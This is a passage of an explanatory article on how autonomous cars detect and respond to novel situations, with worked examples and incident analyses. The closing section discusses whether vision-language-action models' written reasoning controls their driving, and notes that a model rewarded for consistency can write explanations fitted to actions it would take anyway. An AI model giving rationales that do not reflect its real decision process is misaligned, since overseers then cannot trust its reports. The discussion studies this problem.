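A car often can't tell that a situation is unfamiliar. If a detector checks prediction errors in blocks of 50 and receives 10 errors a second, each block takes five seconds to fill, and the error of a three-second forecast isn't fully known until three seconds have passed. In Tempe, Uber's car first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. Such a detector is better suited to a lasting change, such as snowfall, than to a child running into the road.

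The unfamiliar scenes in these tests were also altered recordings. Guo and Su moved recorded tracks by about half a metre on average and at most a metre, which raised the forecasters' average error from 1.17 to 2.89 metres. They intend these shifts to represent hazards such as snow, sensor faults and emergency vehicles cutting in, but the experiment doesn't show that real hazards change traffic in the same way.

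### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction uses past errors to put a margin around each new forecast. In its simplest form, it has three steps:

1. Run the forecaster on n recorded cases that it did not train on, and measure the error in each.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the tolerated rate of misses.
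3. Draw a circle with that error as its radius around each new forecast.

With 999 recorded cases and a tolerance of 5%, the radius is the 950th smallest error. The method guarantees that:

P(new error ≤ radius) ≥ 1 − α

This holds even for a bad forecaster, though its circle will be larger. If the new case comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the first 950.

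Novelty breaks the assumption that the new case comes from the same source as the earlier ones, as when a snow-covered junction follows a set of dry ones. If forecast errors follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1.17 metres, the ordinary average in Guo and Su's tests, the true position lies within 3.5 metres of the forecast 95% of the time. If the average error rises to 2.89 metres, that share falls to 70%, but the stated probability will still be 95%. Guo and Su make a similar objection to uncertainty estimates in general, since their calibration assumes that the training data represent the conditions in which the car drives.

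The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If one scene in 10,000 is novel and the circle misses in every novel scene, the overall success rate falls by at most 0.01 percentage points.

Engineers can turn the method into an alarm that sounds when a new error is larger than 99% of the recorded ones. The guarantee then limits false alarms to about 1% of ordinary cases, where its assumption holds. It sets no minimum on the share of novel cases the alarm will catch.

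### Familiar objects in strange places

A lorry carrying traffic lights is made up of familiar objects, and its path is easy to forecast. In *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025) call such a scene a semantic anomaly, meaning familiar objects in a combination that doesn't fit the driving context. Their method, SAVANT, has a vision-language model describe the street, the infrastructure, the movable objects and the environment separately, then judge whether the whole scene is consistent. This raised recall, the share of anomalies detected, by about 18.5 percentage points compared with simply asking the model whether the scene was anomalous.

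Brusnicki and colleagues used SAVANT to label about 10,000 real images, with people correcting some of the labels, and trained a smaller model to answer in one step. The smaller model reached 90.8% recall and 93.8% accuracy. On an evenly balanced test set, these figures imply false alarms on about 3% of ordinary images.

A monitor that works on video in real time did much worse. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that takes half a second per check, down from about 25 seconds. On clips from a British hazard-perception test, it caught 51 of 66 hazards but also flagged 84 of 180 ordinary stretches of video. Overall accuracy is a misleading measure for a detector of rare events like this one. When the researchers compressed the model further, it caught only seven hazards, but its accuracy rose from 59.8% to 68.7% because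 it rarely raised an alarm and most of the video was ordinary.

Runwal and colleagues aimed for 90% recall and 80% precision, the share of alarms that are correct. They consider the precision target met, but they measured the 82.8% precision on still images, 79% of which showed damaged roads. On video, precision was 37.8%. They conclude that the monitor must not be the only safety layer.

### Why most alarms would be false

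Suppose one scene in 10,000 is truly novel, and an alarm catches 95% of these but also misfires on 1% of ordinary scenes. A million scenes would produce:

| | Novel | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alarms | 95 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct, or about one in 106. With the false-alarm rates of Guo and Su's 2026 detector, about one alarm in 2,500 would be correct on highways and one in 4,100 in dense traffic. For half of its alarms to be correct, the detector could give a false alarm on only about one in 10,500 ordinary scenes.

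If a car encounters a new scene every 10 seconds, a 1% false-alarm rate produces a false alarm about every 17 minutes. A robotaxi that stopped each time would be useless, and stopping on a fast road would be dangerous.

Requiring two detectors to raise the alarm together could help a great deal. If both have the rates in the example and their errors are independent, together they would flag one ordinary scene in 10,000 and 90% of novel ones. About 47% of the joint alarms would then be correct. But low sun that causes an error in one camera-based detector will probably cause one in another, so the real gain would be smaller. Runwal and colleagues suggest requiring several detections in a row, which has the same weakness and also delays the alarm.

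The right response to an alarm also depends on where the car is. During a flood warning, perhaps one scene in 100 is novel, and the same alarm would be correct about half the time. A novelty detector therefore needs its own good prior for how often novel scenes occur in the current conditions.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

A detector may correctly flag an object as unfamiliar even though the object doesn't matter for driving. A car may never have encountered a billboard with a picture of a stop sign on it, but it should drive past. If it brakes because the detector flagged the billboard, it could be hit from behind.

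The opposite case is worse because every method may fail to raise an alarm. When lorries block the whole road, a detector of unknown objects finds none, because lorries are familiar. The lorries stay where they are, as forecast, so no prediction error builds up and the conformal circle contains each lorry's true position. If the expert in the training data always drove round obstacles, the models in an ensemble may all produce the same plan to drive round the lorries. A language model might recognise that the road is closed, but the planner would still have to act on that. The unfamiliar part is the action the car needs to take, and none of the other methods measures that directly.

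The visible scene can also be a poor guide to how accurate the forecasts are. Guo and Su (2025) show a drive in which the forecaster switched between its low-error and high-error modes even though the number of road users, their speeds and the look of the scene hardly changed.

*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that judges the car's action together with the scene. A vision-language model watches a short video clip and decides whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. The monitor then compares this decision with what the car did. Not stopping for a stop sign pictured on a billboard counts as normal, while driving over a fire hose laid across the lane counts as an anomaly.

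On 235 generated clips, the monitor caught 85 of 110 wrong actions, while a model that evaluated the video in one step caught 59. The monitor also raised more false alarms, flagging 15 of 125 correct actions compared with the other model's nine. In a variant of the test with hand-marked decision times, the monitor caught 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless, but only 19 of 40 cases of the more dangerous mistake, in which the car failed to react to an unusual hazard.

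Extra training did not solve the problem of novelty, because the monitor also does worse on scenes unlike its training data. A version trained on some of the clips scored 93.6% on new clips of the same scenarios but only about 73% on groups of scenes it had not trained on. The monitor also judges an action only after the car has taken it, and the variant with hand-marked times took a median of 47 seconds per clip. For now, the monitor could help engineers search recordings for mistakes, but it is too slow to prevent a crash.

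## What can a car do once its predictions no longer hold?

A car that detects an unfamiliar situation is usually still moving, so it has to choose an action at once. It can pick a more cautious path, assume fixed limits on what other road users might do, stop, ask a person, or try to reason about the scene. Each option replaces the failed prediction with another expectation, which can also be wrong.

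### Choosing a plan by its worst score

Robust imitative planning (RIP), which detects novelty from disagreement between several models, also uses the disagreement to choose a path. Each model k scores a path y in a scene x by how likely an expert would be to drive it. Filos and colleagues tried two ways of combining the scores of K models:

Worst case: choose the y that maximises min over k of ln q_k(y | x)

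Average: choose the y that maximises (1/K) Σ ln q_k(y | x)

Suppose three models give three paths these scores, where a score closer to zero is better:

| Path | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | −1 | −1 | −10 | −4.0 | −10 |
| Slow down in lane | −5 | −5 | −6 | −5.3 | −6 |
| Swerve left | −9 | −2 | −8 | −6.3 | −9 |

The worst-case planner slows down because that option's worst score, −6, is the best of the three. The averaging planner drives on. If model 3 had scored driving on at −16, the average for driving on would have been −6 and both planners would have slowed down. One model's low score therefore changes the averaging planner's choice only if it is low enough.

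On CARNOVEL, the simulator benchmark with unfamiliar roads, the planners completed these percentages of trials without an infraction:

| Score used | Unusual turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 87 | 63 | 88 | 42 |
| Average | 84 | 65 | 98 | 38 |
| Best | 69 | 51 | 75 | 6 |

The differences between the first two rows are small compared with the margins of error. The planner in the third row also has an ensemble, but it picks the path with the highest score from any single model, and it did much worse. So the benefit comes from combining the scores cautiously, and training several models isn't enough.

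All these scores measure how closely a path resembles expert driving, not how dangerous it is, so the worst-case planner may also reject waiting at a blocked road if the expert never did it. A single badly trained model can also rule out a good path, so Filos and colleagues mention softer rules that use a low percentile of the path's scores instead of the minimum.

When the researchers limited the planner's candidate paths to 64 typical ones from the expert's driving, it ran 20 times faster and did no worse in familiar scenes. But it did noticeably worse in unfamiliar ones, presumably because the right path was often not among the 64.

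Filos and colleagues acknowledge that cautious planning does not always let a car recover. They built a version that hands control to an expert when its models disagree too much, then trains on the expert's driving during the trip. Its success rate on the hardest CARNOVEL tasks rose with the number of demonstrations. But the expert was CARLA's autopilot, which is always available, and continued training can make a model lose what it learned earlier.

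### Assuming bounded behaviour instead of likely behaviour

A planner can also stop asking what other road users will probably do and set limits on what they might do. The best-known version is responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed in 2017. Its rule for following another car is to keep at least this distance:

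d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond and may accelerate at a rate of up to a during that time. It then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than b_max. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the response time is half a second, and a, b_min and b_max are 2, 4 and 8 m/s². The distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. The formula doesn't include probabilities, so the rear car is safe however rarely drivers brake that hard, provided the cars stay within the assumed limits. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, the last term nearly disappears and the rear car needs 65 metres.

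RSS has similar rules for sideways distance, right of way and places with a limited view. IEEE 2846, an engineering standard from 2022, applies the general idea without requiring these formulas. It lists the assumptions a safety model must make about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of others, such as how hard the car ahead may brake, but leaves the values open. Two developers can therefore follow the standard and keep different distances. Lowering b_max from 8 to 6 m/s², for instance, shortens the distance in the example from 40 metres to 32.

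Such limits might have helped in some of the crashes that followed wrong forecasts. To keep its distance from the pickup towed backwards in Phoenix, a car needs to know how fast the pickup is moving along the road and that part of it is in the lane, but it doesn't have to predict which way the pickup will turn. Limits on other road users' behaviour help less when the road itself is unusual, because a car can't use them to work out how deep the water is or whether a row of cones closes a lane.

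### Why a car cannot guard against everything

Wider limits protect against more behaviour but leave the car less room to move. Suppose cars on a motorway are travelling at 20 m/s with gaps of 30 metres, and an autonomous car has to join at the same speed. With the values above, it needs 40 metres in front and 40 behind, plus about 5 for its own length. None of the gaps is long enough, so it waits at the end of the slip road. People merge into such traffic every day because other drivers make room.

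This is the freezing robot problem again. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause, who argued in 2010 that better separate forecasts would not solve it, proposed predicting the robot's path and everyone else's together:

P(all paths) ∝ Π P(path_i) × Π ψ(path_i, path_j)

The model multiplies the separate forecasts, including one for the robot, by a factor ψ for each pair of paths. ψ is close to one when the two paths stay apart and close to zero when they nearly collide. In the most probable combination of paths, everyone shifts a little, and the robot follows its own path from that combination. The robot can move again, but it now depends on a prior that people will cooperate, which fails when a driver is looking at a phone.

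Contingency planning is a partial answer to this dilemma. The planner computes one shared path for the next moment, followed by a separate branch for each way the situation might develop. If J is the cost of a stretch of path and p_k the probability of development k, it minimises:

J(shared) + Σ p_k J(branch_k)

It also requires each branch to be safe in its own future. Only the shared part has to be safe in all of them.

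Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 12 m/s when another car edges out of a driveway 40 metres ahead. Braking at 4 m/s², the ego vehicle needs 18 metres to stop, so it can keep its speed for about 1.8 seconds and still stop in time. If the other driver's intention will be clear by then, it doesn't need to slow down yet. If the intention will take three seconds to become clear, the ego vehicle can slow gently from the start, at about 1.2 m/s², and still be able to either stop or continue. A planner that required one path to be safe whether or not the other car pulled out would plan a full stop, while one that relied on the more likely outcome might drive past the last point at which it could stop in time.

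The method covers only the futures that have a branch in the plan. Five road users with three possible actions each produce 243 combinations, so the planner has to leave out most of them, probably the least likely ones. The calculation also assumes that the car will soon learn which future it is in. If a lorry hides the driveway for another two seconds, the plan becomes unsafe unless the planner has allowed for the delay.

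A car that has already frozen may need to relax its rules. RAD, the rule-based planner in Ghosh and colleagues' study, does so when it detects a blockage. On a subset of the interPlan benchmark, a reward for getting closer to the destination raised RAD's score from 84.3 to 90.2, and relaxing the rules raised it to 93.0. But a rule that lets a car pass a crashed vehicle could also send it around a patrol car that is holding back traffic, so the planner still has to judge why the road is blocked.

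### Stopping on a false belief

If a car can't find a good plan, it can stop where it is or pull over. Companies call the state they aim for a "minimal risk condition". Stopping is attractive because a stationary car needs few predictions about what others will do, but the car still has to decide where to stop and whether it is safe to move there.

A car's response can make a crash worse, as happened with a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise, which braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull over after a side impact. As it did so, it dragged the woman underneath it about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph before stopping again.

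Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact, because a car left in a traffic lane may cause another crash. Here the car pulled over on the assumption that nobody was in the way, just after its perception had failed to identify what it had hit. Suppose, using invented figures, that waiting in the lane has a 1% chance of a collision with a harm of 100, and that moving with a person underneath has a harm of 10,000. Waiting then has an expected harm of 1, so moving is worse whenever the chance that someone is under the car exceeds one in 10,000. A car that has just been tracking a pedestrian directly ahead can't be 99.99% sure that nobody is underneath.

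California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed their software so that they would stay stopped after a similar collision. This addresses the dragging, but a stopped car can also cause harm, for example by blocking an ambulance.

### When many cars ask for help at once

A driverless car that has stopped usually requests help from a person. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about their remote assistance staff. According to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Tesla's staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. None of the seven companies would disclose how often its cars request help.

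Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). This is enough as long as the cars need help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off the traffic lights there.

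The cars already had a suitable rule. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But they sometimes requested confirmation from an agent before going, a precaution Waymo had introduced when its service was much smaller.

The fullest account is Waymo's (2026) filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. Waymo detected some dark traffic lights as early as noon, and for several hours its cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests to agents for confirmation rose far above their usual level. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

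Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo attributes some of the stops to other causes, such as congestion. People had to retrieve the remaining cars, including some parked out of the way of traffic.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 retrievals, which fits Waymo's figures. It says that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. It also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is probably the number of stops rather than cars.

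A small increase in requests can overwhelm a service like this. Suppose, with invented figures, that each request takes an agent 30 seconds, so 70 agents can answer 140 a minute. If 3,000 cars each send one request an hour, 50 arrive a minute and agents answer them at once. If 800 of those cars start sending a request every five minutes, the total rises to about 197 a minute. The queue then grows until so many cars are waiting, and not sending new requests, that agents can keep up. By then each request takes more than two and a half minutes, mostly in the queue. If those 800 cars sent requests half as often, about 117 would arrive a minute and there would be almost no queue.

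Real queues can get worse than this when a waiting car blocks others. Legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes in a Stanford CIS post that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then have to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

Koopman, the safety engineer, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. Waymo's account largely supports him, since most of the cars drove on without having to be retrieved. But the rule for when a car requests help is also part of the design, and it worked only if few cars requested help at once.

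Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, which reduces requests. Within a marked area, a car can start with a much stronger prior that a dark light is off, rather than hidden or misread. This should help with the next power cut, but an earthquake or a large evacuation could lead thousands of cars to send requests about a different problem at once.

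### When the answer is wrong

A prompt answer from remote assistance doesn't help if it is wrong. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) gives preliminary findings on an empty Waymo that stopped for a school bus picking up children in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. The car sent a query to remote assistance about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

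All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and Waymo said that its system can reject an agent's suggestions. The Austin case shows that this protection can fail, but not how often it does. The protection is also weakest when a car needs help, because the uncertainty that triggers a request for help also makes it harder for the system to detect a wrong answer.

The car could still combine the answer with its own evidence. Suppose it had estimated a 90% chance that the signals were active, and that agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active falls from 90% to about 16%. That is still far too high to drive past children, so the car should wait and ask again. The NTSB hasn't said how the car weighed the agent's answer.

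Markey's report also raises concerns about message delay. Waymo's average one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for agents in the US and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines. This could matter if an agent's answer affected a moving car, but the stationary cars in San Francisco had two-minute waits, which were hundreds of times longer than these delays. The NTSB has not reported that message delay played any part in what happened in Austin.

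### Models that reason before they drive

Another response is to have the car work out what an unfamiliar scene requires. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and produces a short written explanation and a path. In principle, it can combine pieces of general knowledge that never appeared together in its driving data. For example, it could infer that lorries across every lane mean the road is closed for now, so the car should wait.

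In NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1*, from 2025, a vision-language model first writes what it will do and which features of the scene are the reason. A diffusion decoder then turns the result into a path. NVIDIA trained the model on explanations that link each driving decision to its causes, then used reinforcement learning to reward sound reasoning, good paths and agreement between the two. NVIDIA reports up to 12% better planning accuracy in difficult cases than a version that outputs only a path, and fewer close encounters with other road users in closed-loop simulation. These are the company's own tests, and they measure an average improvement, so they don't show that the model can find a response missing from its training.

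Such training needs many labelled examples of rare events. In *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning*, Kannan (2026) describes a dataset from Motional, a robotaxi developer, with 20,000 clips (105 hours) chosen from 10,000 hours of driving. Its 247,000 labels cover where things are, why an action is right and what might happen if the car did something else. The last kind is the most unusual, because ordinary recordings show only what the driver did. Kannan gives no results for a car trained on the data, and the clips will still leave out many kinds of rare events.

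In closed-loop driving, adding Ghosh and colleagues' language-model planner, LAD, to RAD raised RAD's score on interPlan by only two points. On ordinary nuPlan scenes, it raised the score only from 92.31 to 92.35. LAD by itself scored 78.4 on those scenes, slightly above the 77.1 of PlanTF, the planner it builds on. A better controller, the software that turns a path into steering, raised LAD's score to 82.5, so the original controller accounted for part of LAD's gap to rule-based planning.

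### Does the stated reasoning control the car?

While driving, LAD's reasoning is limited to filling in two blanks in a fixed sentence, one for the type of scenario and one for the car's action, such as following a lane or turning left. The sentence has no place for a reason for the action. In training, the scenario types came from a list of 75, so the model may have no good way to describe a scene outside that list.

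LAD can also leave out the sentence and plan directly from the scene. Cutting the text short at random points during training did not reduce planning performance. The LAD paper argues that the plan draws on the text, because adding descriptions of the car's action to the training data improved the score by about one point. But that experiment didn't compare the same trained model driving with and without its text, so training on the descriptions may have improved the model's understanding of scenes without the text affecting any particular plan.

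In the combined planner, the text has even less influence on what the car does. A rule-based scorer chooses among LAD's path and those generated by rules. If it picks a different path from LAD's, the text explains a plan that the car didn't follow.

Agreement between a model's text and its path is weak evidence that the text controls the path, since both can come from the same view of the scene. The two can also agree because most driving is ordinary. If a model writes "continue" in 95% of scenes and its path independently continues in 95%, they will agree in 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of scenes. NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning improved the consistency of Alpamayo's reasoning and actions by 37%, but a model can also get a reward for consistency by writing a sentence that suits the path it would have chosen anyway.

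A better test is to change the model's reasoning text and leave the scene alone. If researchers replace "wait for the lorries to move" with "continue" and the planned path stays the same, the text wasn't controlling the path. They should run this test on rare scenes in particular, because models' paths did not reliably follow their reasoning in the KITScenes LongTail study.

Giving the reasoning closer control over the driving would make the car safer only if the reasoning were right. SimLingo's descriptions included cars and cyclists that weren't there. If it had followed those descriptions, it would have kept its distance from an imaginary car while approaching real people.
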